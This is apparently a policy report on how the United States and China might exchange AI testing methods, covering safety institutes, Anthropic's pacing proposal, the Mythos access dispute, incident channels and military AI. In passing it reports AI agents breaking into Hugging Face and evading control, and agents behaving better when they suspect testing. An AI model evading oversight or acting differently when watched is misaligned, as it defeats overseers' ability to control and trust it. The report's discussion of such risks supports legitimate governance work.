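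A Chinese delegation could therefore bring either its binding rules or Framework 3.0 to a testing exchange. The binding rules show what the state enforces, but much of that concerns content and consumer protection. Framework 3.0 is closer to what Bessent seems to want, but it is voluntary. That matters little for comparing methods, since a good way to catch a model deceiving its evaluators is useful whether or not the law requires it. If the two governments wanted a mutual duty to test, each would need a new rule.

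### Other governments and their two clubs

Governments already have a group for comparing AI tests, but China is not a member. The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tasks on the same model, sometimes in their own languages, and compare the scores. They have found that small differences in the set-up can change a result, even among partners who trust each other and share their notes.

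Most of these countries do not have a leading AI company, so their interest is different from Washington's. They want to know whether they can rely on models that other countries build. A ministry in Nairobi that is choosing between Claude and Alibaba's Qwen would benefit from comparable scores for both. Leaving out China is therefore a serious gap, although the institutes can download open-weight Chinese models and test them without China's help.

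China has put its own diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai. China proposed WAICO in 2025 as a broad organisation for AI governance and development, with an emphasis on poorer countries, so it does not duplicate the network's technical work. Xiao writes that some in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mainly about prosperity and reliable supplies, so the two have little in common except that each gathers countries around one of the rivals.

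Joining the other side's group would be a political act for either the United States or China. A bilateral exchange avoids that, and could still use the network's practice of running the same test in several places. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using both the US-China dialogue, for joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities, and the national institutes, for the technical capacity to verify them.

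### Anthropic's evaluators and the fear of a Chinese lead

The most detailed proposal from an AI company came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

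His first step is to put independent evaluators inside each laboratory. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The precedent is bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In ordinary tests, outsiders see only the finished model and whatever the company chooses to explain. An embedded evaluator can also see whether the company trained the model to do well on the test, or skipped a check because the launch date was near. Anthropic committed to this at once, and in November Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work with embedded evaluators had begun.

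The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. With China, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks. (Alignment is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.) A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would come later, and a full pause would come last. So he considers a testing agreement one of the easier things to ask of China.

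In the essay, Amodei is much less willing to separate safety from military competition when he discusses the speed of AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would leave Chinese projects able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He therefore argues that they should keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) by denying China advanced chips and preventing the theft or copying of models. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would also give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

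Anthropic has held this view about chips for some time. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the military argument incomplete. He argues that a country with a better model still needs factories, minerals, engineers and trained units to build and use drones, and that it might lead in one ability while trailing in another. He also points out that an overwhelming American lead could tempt China to act before it lost the chance. This is a good objection to treating "the lead" as a single quantity, but it is less persuasive about cyberattacks, where the model carries out much of the attack and needs few factories.

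The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses a model of a two-player race developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how much harm losing control would do, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. In one of the four resulting situations, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. Amodei expects this and wants to block the sprint with chip controls. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the player behind comes to believe that a catastrophe would do serious harm.

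A two-player model leaves out most of what governments and companies do. But if its conclusion is even roughly right, testing talks have a use that the lead-based argument doesn't account for. Showing Chinese officials good evidence that agents evade control would make them less inclined to race recklessly, and would probably give the People's Liberation Army little help. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei's essay devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

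Beijing noticed the same emphasis, and when Reuters asked about the essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. An analysis from Fudan University of Anthropic's earlier proposal for a conditional pause discusses how the company built an "AI Safety Narrative" under the heading of long-term positioning.

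American critics are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down, and a slower race would suit the leader. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company has since accepted a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the following one. The 14-day wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The proposal may still be right, but these facts give Chinese readers ordinary reasons for doubt.

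### The request for Mythos

Anthropic has already refused a Chinese request for access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model, introduced in April 2026, is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to the US government and about 40 partner organisations, for defensive work. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to give Beijing access at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment. According to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report, this was not an official request from the Chinese government. It nevertheless alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and some American officials took it as proof that Beijing would use any channel to get American models.

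The Chinese side had a defensible reason to ask for access to Mythos, since a government wants to know how well a rival's model can find security flaws in its banks and power stations. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the one closed American model that Beijing privately fears. But anyone who can test how well such a model finds flaws can also use it to find them, and Anthropic's refusal is hard to fault on those grounds.

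In June the American government used its own control over access, telling Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Fable 5, the public version, to US citizens. The order would have excluded even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company took both models off the market. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the government gave the order partly because of a suspicion that a group with links to China had obtained access. Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos, according to ChinaTechNews' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

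If a foreign employee of Anthropic could not use Mythos, a Chinese government tester certainly could not. An agreement that required each side to open its best models to the other's testers would therefore have failed within two months of Mythos's launch. Beijing would have learned nothing about the model it was worried about from an agreement to compare methods, though that agreement would have survived.

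### OpenAI, Google and the White House Accord

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's plan within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies had already signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. That same month, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for urgent action on the risks of more general AI.

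OpenAI has a particular reason to want common standards, because its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was very good at hacking. The outside testers later said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The episode shows that a company will sometimes delay its work out of caution, but that competition can soon outweigh that caution. The competitor that triggers OpenAI's clause could be Chinese, so Chinese testing practice already has some bearing on American safety.

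On 29 September 2026, days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

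The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies have promised to meet regularly and work on standards.

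For a testing agreement, the accord's lack of a common method matters more than its lack of penalties. Six companies with six auditors may test the same danger in six ways, which would leave an American delegation with no single American method to show its Chinese counterparts. The accord also applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not cover every firm that turns those models into military products. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Palantir and Microsoft among the companies whose leaders attended but did not sign.

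### Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies publish less about their tests. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that only five of the country's ten leading model developers had reported safety test results with even one release over the past year.

The figure measures publication, and a company may test without publishing. Regulators also require some assessments before a public launch. A Chinese developer may even have a reason to withhold results, because a high score for attack skill could attract American sanctions, which Bessent has already raised as a possibility for Chinese AI companies. For the talks, though, unpublished testing has much the same effect as no testing, since the other side cannot tell them apart.

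Interest in AI safety is growing in China. Concordia found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She also reports that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, so Chinese developers could have useful contributions to make to an exchange.

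Zhipu and MiniMax have listed their shares, and Moonshot is reportedly moving towards a listing. Zhao observes that a company whose funding depends on growth has reason to release products faster, while one that cannot pay for enough computing may have to slow down. Neither situation gives a company much reason to spend time on a test that its competitors skip.

### How a laboratory becomes a military supplier

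Anthropic reached the US armed forces through other companies. In late 2024, some months before its own Pentagon contract, it joined Palantir to bring Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) discusses this alongside the history of Project Maven, which the Pentagon created to turn huge amounts of sensor data into usable intelligence. Maven and similar systems began with software that recognised objects in images and grew to include targeting support and planning. NATO has bought a version of the Maven platform, through which Claude reportedly reached classified networks.

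The developer's control over the model weakens as the model passes to military users. The developer trains the model and gives it rules about what to refuse. A cloud company then runs a copy on a classified network, Palantir connects that copy to military data and tools, and an officer asks it questions. The developer may not be able to see those questions, but the model still has the refusals it was trained to give.

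Those restrictions caused the dispute that became public in March 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon would not accept them and treated the company as a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it could not safely depend on. Anthropic sued, and Semafor reported in June that the case was continuing.

Wei and Shu approach the underlying problem from the state's side, in a conceptual paper with no experiments. A supplier can change a model with an update, withdraw it, or leave the military unable to find out why the model refused to answer. They want armed forces to treat models as replaceable parts of a system that the state owns, with its own rules, records and human approval. If armies adopt this design, testing the commercial model will be even less useful for predicting how the military system behaves, because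 much of that behavior will depend on what the state has built around the model.

The dispute also suggests what kind of testing agreement the Pentagon would accept. Because the Pentagon objects to an American company's limits on its software, it is unlikely to welcome conditions that American diplomats negotiate with China. It would probably support an agreement that exempted the military's own versions of the software.

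In China, the laboratory may have no agreement with the military. The developer of an open-weight model can become a military supplier without signing a contract in which it could restrict the model's use.

### Whether a supplier can be a neutral subject of a test

Companies in other industries sell to armies and still submit to civilian inspection. Boeing builds the 737 airliner and also the P-8, a navy patrol aircraft based on it. Foreign regulators certify the airliner without asking to see the P-8's sensors. Amodei also used aviation as a model in June, when he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block a dangerous model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

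The comparison with aircraft certification holds for some tests. Testing whether an agent hides its actions from its supervisors is rather like testing whether a wing cracks, because every user wants to know the result and it does not help an enemy much. The comparison fails for tests of cyber skills. A civilian model's cyber score largely applies to the military copy as well, whereas certifying a 737 reveals nothing about how well the P-8, its military derivative, hunts submarines.

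A supplier also has reasons to distort the results. It may want to look harmless to a regulator and formidable to a defence ministry, and both can draw on the same cyber test. It could also lose a contract if it discloses something its military customer wants withheld. An outside auditor reduces the risk of distorted results, provided the auditor chooses the tests and can see the full records. The pressure to withhold results remains, because an auditor cannot publish what the government has classified.

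The Chinese government may not consider an American auditor independent. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is decent evidence that the company is not simply an arm of the state, but the Mythos order is equally good evidence that the state can decide within days who may use Anthropic's models. Americans would have similar doubts about a Chinese evaluator reporting on DeepSeek, and China's rules also give outside evaluators no right to be in the laboratory.

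A company that supplies an army can therefore take part in a shared test, but the other country has no good reason to regard it as neutral. Both governments have to be able to trust the test itself, which each can try on its own models. This would fit Cai's demand for reciprocity and keep Trump's models closed, but neither government would learn how the other's models had scored.

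## Choosing the form of the agreement

The United States and China have created a dialogue on AI but have not settled what it should produce. Outside experts' proposals range from regular meetings of testers to joint control of the world's AI chips. These proposals are easiest to compare by how much each government would have to give up, because the more a government gives up, the more it will worry about what the other side's military is doing.

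### Comparing notes without making promises

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposes the least demanding arrangement. The governments would agree to keep exchanging information about dangers and tests, and would not have to sign anything else. They would leave less sensitive subjects to Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts who have no authority to negotiate. If a technical exchange looked too risky, the two sides would discuss their general approach to testing instead.

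Suppose American testers found that AI agents behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The testers could explain which signs of suspicion they look for, and Chinese testers could look for the same signs in Qwen or DeepSeek. Neither government would have promised to run the test or report the score. If China later stopped taking part, the United States would lose a source of ideas but no protection it had relied on.

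MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, turn the same idea into an agenda. It covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could badly damage infrastructure. Specialists from both governments would compare how they test for each risk before release and how they reduce it. Neither government's decision to adopt a test would depend on the other agreeing to adopt it, and the two would not aim for shared norms.

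The two governments might still reach an understanding. MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. In their reading, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce the policy, since each already wanted to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons for his own reasons. A statement about testing could work the same way, with each government announcing a practice it meant to follow anyway.

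They would keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source developers out of the talks. One side or the other would like to trade for each of these. Diplomats call such trading linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also rejects "chips for safety" and wants the two countries to begin with how to test for extreme risks. Singer thinks China now has more to contribute because Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for such risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

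Whether safety talks stay separate from other disputes depends largely on who attends. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting was about military applications. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recalls that the American experts presented the areas of greatest shared risk. He led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so his account probably deserves more weight. On either account, the technical conversation Washington wanted did not happen.

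It is not obvious whom each side should send next time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, from the testing office at NIST to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. Responsibility in China is similarly scattered. The American list includes the National Security Agency and the Chinese list includes the People's Liberation Army, so choosing delegates raises the question of military involvement even for a purely technical exchange.

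### A standing dialogue on incidents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has produced two designs for a communication channel on AI accidents, and they treat the armed forces differently. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh presented the earlier one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* in mid-2026. The US and Chinese governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal, but using it would be voluntary. They would share technical facts about urgent events, such as a malfunctioning autonomous system or a gang's theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

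Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel, because they suspect that military channels are the most likely to fail when relations worsen. The existing Defense Telephone Link is also slow, since a call requires 48 hours' notice. One civilian option pairs the State Department and the American testing office with China's Foreign Ministry and its internet regulator. Triolo thinks a channel can't work until domestic reporting rules are in place, but Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel now because those rules may take too long.

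Clearly hostile attacks by a state would be handled through other channels, and this one would not be used to argue about blame. This is a sensible way to keep the channel civilian, but it is hard to apply early in an incident. A call would help most in the first hour, when the staff of a hacked hospital do not yet know whether a government is behind the attack. Officials would therefore have to use the channel before they knew whether the incident belonged there.

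By September, the institute had a larger design. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would define AI risks and incidents, share information about them and about each country's rules, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its format is borrowed from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups for military and civilian matters. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, presumably including collisions between drones and ships.

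Testers would benefit from this dialogue, although it would not be a testing agreement. If an agent escaped during a test, a joint review could show which barrier failed, and both countries could then test their own barriers. The military subgroups make the design more complete but more fragile. If Beijing froze military contacts over Taiwan, those subgroups would probably stop meeting, and the civilian subgroups could continue only if the coordinating group was willing to work without the military ones.

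### The Center for American Progress's five deliverables

The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wanted the September talks to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. The think tank asked for five results:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
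- a working group, with a date, to share how each country uses testing and restrictions
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI belongs in public
- a statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control

At the September summit, the two governments agreed in principle on the emergency line and set a rough date for another exchange. They did not produce the definition or the declaration on research, and they published separate lists of results instead of a joint statement on losing control of AI. China's account of the talks affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

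The definition of a genuine security threat would matter most for keeping military competition out. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster, which asked Washington to distinguish such a threat from "merely technological competition". If a Chinese model were very good at breaking into power-grid software, an American official would call it a threat because the People's Liberation Army could use it. A Chinese official might call that competition, and say that the threat begins when criminals get hold of the model. The two could still agree on a definition that covered only criminals, terrorists and AI that escapes control. This might be an acceptable beginning, since the Center for American Progress would start with a narrow definition and expand it later.

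The working group would also explore what China means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. If joint testing means testers from both countries examining the same model, it goes well beyond comparing methods. In June, the US government barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's strongest models. The declaration on research would be much easier to carry out, because it does not depend on China doing the same. If American laboratories published a good way of controlling agents, Chinese developers could build it into their open models, and everyone who used those models, including armies, would be a little safer.

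### Agreements that limit what either side can build

McGuire hopes for a future agreement that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for turning the present dialogue into a negotiation. This is not quite fair, because McGuire calls an effective agreement "unattainable" for now and would limit the current talks to safety. He would first close the gaps in American chip controls, so that the US lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then have reason to negotiate and comply, because it would fear both falling further behind and getting caught if it cheated.

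McGuire's plan separates the agendas but makes the eventual agreement depend on the outcome of the competition. Some of his own evidence counts against the plan. He reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. An offer from a country that had just doubled its lead would look like an attempt to do that. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. It might well do the same in AI. Washington would also have less reason to accept limits on itself if it were two years ahead.

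Other proposals would limit AI development directly and much sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People would keep access to today's safe applications. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a similar deal, called Plan A, and describes it year by year. Its aim is to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

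Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move the chips into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies could keep training models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend up to a decade making AI safe. The plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would still regulate its own companies.

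Plan A could hardly exempt military AI, because an army could train a dangerous model on the same chips, and an exempt military data centre would be the obvious place to cheat. Plan A expects about 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found and assumes that a cheating government would use the rest to train the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that such a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way, which is one reason the plan aims for the agreement to achieve its purpose within roughly that time.

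Even a deal about chips would need safety tests, since someone has to judge whether models at the current ceiling are safe enough for the ceiling to be raised. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because a dispute over a test result could stop the whole agreement.

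*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an agreement to cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. The countries would set a fixed initial period and create an organisation to specify when it would be safe to relax the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Governments are more likely to sign if they know they can leave, but the exit clause means that a military crisis could end even a very strict agreement within four months.

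Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kimmel thinks that China may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it would hesitate to offer the openness they need. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That first step would be closer to Sheehan's parallel approach than to a treaty.

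### The case for putting military AI in the same talks

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed US-China talks that would start with military AI and mostly leave commercial AI alone. They reasoned that the Trump administration did not want to burden American companies, and that talks on military uses would not do so. Senior officials from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department would attend the talks, which would seek norms for one military use at a time.

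China's record gives this idea some support. It submitted a paper on regulating military AI to a United Nations weapons conference in 2021 and joined the statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, but it refused to sign a broader American-led declaration on responsible military use. Camp and Bachman conclude that two-way talks on specific issues offer more flexibility than a sweeping text. They suggest drawing ideas from a Track II group that simulates typical military uses of AI to work out rules for AI weapons.

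Their argument about companies is weaker now than when they made it. The administration has since set up a process for reviewing frontier models and forced Anthropic to take two models off the market temporarily. The US government no longer leaves commercial AI alone, so military talks have lost one of their advantages over civilian ones.

The risk of war is a better reason to include military AI. War on the Rocks recounts that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to fighting each other because of a false intelligence report that AI had produced. It also cites research in which some language models, including DeepSeek's, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker at a Geneva conference said that if any set of issues unites the two countries, it is anxiety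 about AI's effect on national security and the danger of "sleepwalking" into conflict.

Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security with each other since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) explains that a shared interest in avoiding unintended escalation kept these talks going through periods of high tension. So military subjects do not always make the other side leave the talks. But these participants can keep talking more easily because they cannot commit their governments to anything. China-US Focus suggests bringing defence departments into future official talks, yet expects the most productive discussions of AI and military security to remain unofficial.

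An official from a Track II meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop (2024) that if one country's military AI destroyed the other's equipment or killed someone, the other side would normally assume it was deliberate. The country responsible could not prove otherwise, the official said, without extensive earlier work on safety standards and openness about the technology. Records from testing a commercial chatbot would not help it much, because they would concern a different system.

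### The gravest risk and the narrow deal

Excluding military AI from the talks could leave the gravest risk untouched. Both countries could test every commercial model for cyber and biological dangers and still go to war because an AI system on a classified network misread a radar track. Military versions of a model may run with fewer restrictions than the public one, and foreign testers never see them. A testing agreement might do harm if it persuaded politicians that the two countries had AI under control.

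Defenders of a narrow deal reply that it can come first. MacCarthy and Schonander think that red lines might follow once a gradual process has restored some trust. McGuire is less hopeful. He expects nuclear weapons to be "likely a class of one", the only military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If he is right, adding drones or targeting software to the agenda would not make limits on them more likely, and it could prevent an exchange that was otherwise possible. Some people also think the gravest risk comes from the laboratories. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against people under current conditions. Civilian tests at least address that danger, although he warns that they cannot reveal every hidden failure.

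The reply justifies signing a narrow deal but does not show that a military one will follow. Comparing biology tests gives neither army a reason to change how it uses AI. The two governments also agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024 without a testing agreement, so military talks do not have to wait for one. It would make more sense to hold testing and military talks at the same time, with different officials, and to let each continue if the other stalls. The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces would be a good place to address AI accidents.

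A more ambitious agreement would make the separation itself its purpose. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI that matches the full range of human abilities. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. Such a group would have to decide what counts as military when military and civilian users share the same model, which is the hardest part of writing any exemption.

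### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel surveyed people with experience of US-China talks: seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks on AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that the dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks.

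The former officials rated only two of the twelve topics above 50 percent for feasibility: reducing nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. Neither is an exchange of testing methods, so they rated any testing topic on the list at 50 percent or lower. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the issues more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable.

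When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk. This result is somewhat more encouraging for testing, because officials can hardly discuss whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without discussing how to find out. A working group on weapons risks might therefore exchange testing methods even if neither government would announce a testing agreement.

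The sample is far too small to rank the topics with confidence. If one of the seven officials had answered 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points, or about 7 percent of the length of the scale. Kimmel writes that the two leading topics only just passed the halfway mark, so one changed answer might have removed either of them. He also found the officials through his professional contacts, and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. None of the officials had served in the Chinese government, whose willingness matters just as much. The survey is better evidence about the groups' expectations than about which topic should come first. It suggests that veterans of failed talks expect less than AI safety specialists do, which is plausible anyway.

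The officials considered nuclear risk one of the two most feasible topics, which counts against the idea that military subjects are always harder. They may have thought so partly because the governments had already reached an understanding on it, and partly because a further statement about human control would require the governments to give up little.

### What each form can bind

| Proposal | What the governments sign | What they share or accept | How far it involves military AI |
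|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Nothing beyond agreeing to meet | Warnings and testing approaches | Only through tests with military uses |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing binding; perhaps parallel statements | Methods for testing and reducing listed risks | Only through tests with military uses |
| Elmgren and Koh | A voluntary channel with provision for renewal | Technical facts about urgent incidents | Excludes clear attacks by a state |
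| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue with set procedures | Definitions, notifications, reviews of incidents | Has military subgroups |
| Center for American Progress | A definition and joint declarations | Testing practice and alignment research | Depends on what counts as a threat |
| Camp and Bachman | Norms for particular military uses | Positions on those uses | Military AI is the main subject |
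| McGuire, in the long run | Limits on both countries' AI development | Constraints, heavier for China | Depends on a wider American lead |
| Plan A | A verified deal on chips and capability | Inspections and a common ceiling | Must cover military computing |

The agreements that are easiest to separate from military competition are also the least binding. An exchange of testing methods can leave out the armed forces because it imposes no obligations that a secret military project could violate. If two governments agree to limit what they build, each has to worry about the systems the limit does not cover, and the armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep such systems. A stricter agreement therefore either includes military AI or leaves a gap that each side expects the other to use.

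A middle option is for governments to bind themselves to procedures without limiting their AI. They could promise in writing to meet twice a year, send people who run tests, and give notice before cancelling a session. These commitments would not put either military at a disadvantage, and each government could see immediately whether the other had kept its word. However, the meetings would make AI models safer only if the testers brought something useful to them.

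## Choosing which tests to share

Testers who meet counterparts from a rival country have to decide what to share, and a good safety test can also be useful to a military. The test may contain most of what a developer needs to build the ability it measures. Its scores show how strong the testers' own models are, and records of successful attacks show what their own defenders missed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The British and American testing offices put the model on "The Last Ones", a practice network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

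If the two offices had sent Beijing everything they had, a Chinese developer could have trained a model on the network until it reliably reached step 32. The software around the model, which lets it run commands and keep notes, might have been even more useful, because it could immediately improve any model's attacks. The logs of the American runs would have shown how the strongest models got through. They would have shown little about American defences, because this network has no defenders, but logs from a network that included a bank's real security software would have shown which steps the software missed.

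The two offices published the average scores themselves, but a pattern of scores can reveal more than the developer intended. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Moonshot's model did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. One explanation is that Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which would include little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model in this way. A Chinese company that shared detailed results could therefore supply evidence for American sanctions.

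### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four kinds of danger in working with a rival. First, safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which makes it more useful as well as better behaved. Second, joint research can help one rival catch up with the other. Third, it can expose secrets unrelated to AI, since officials estimating what AI hackers could do to a power grid have to explain how the grid works. Fourth, a malicious partner could plant a backdoor in shared software.

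Bucknall and colleagues then assess four kinds of research against these risks and rate two as easier to share, one of which is research on verification. Someone who verifies a claim, such as how much computing a company used to train a model, only has to confirm what the other side has already stated. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification can still reveal sensitive information, because an inspector in a data centre may notice how the owner protects it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

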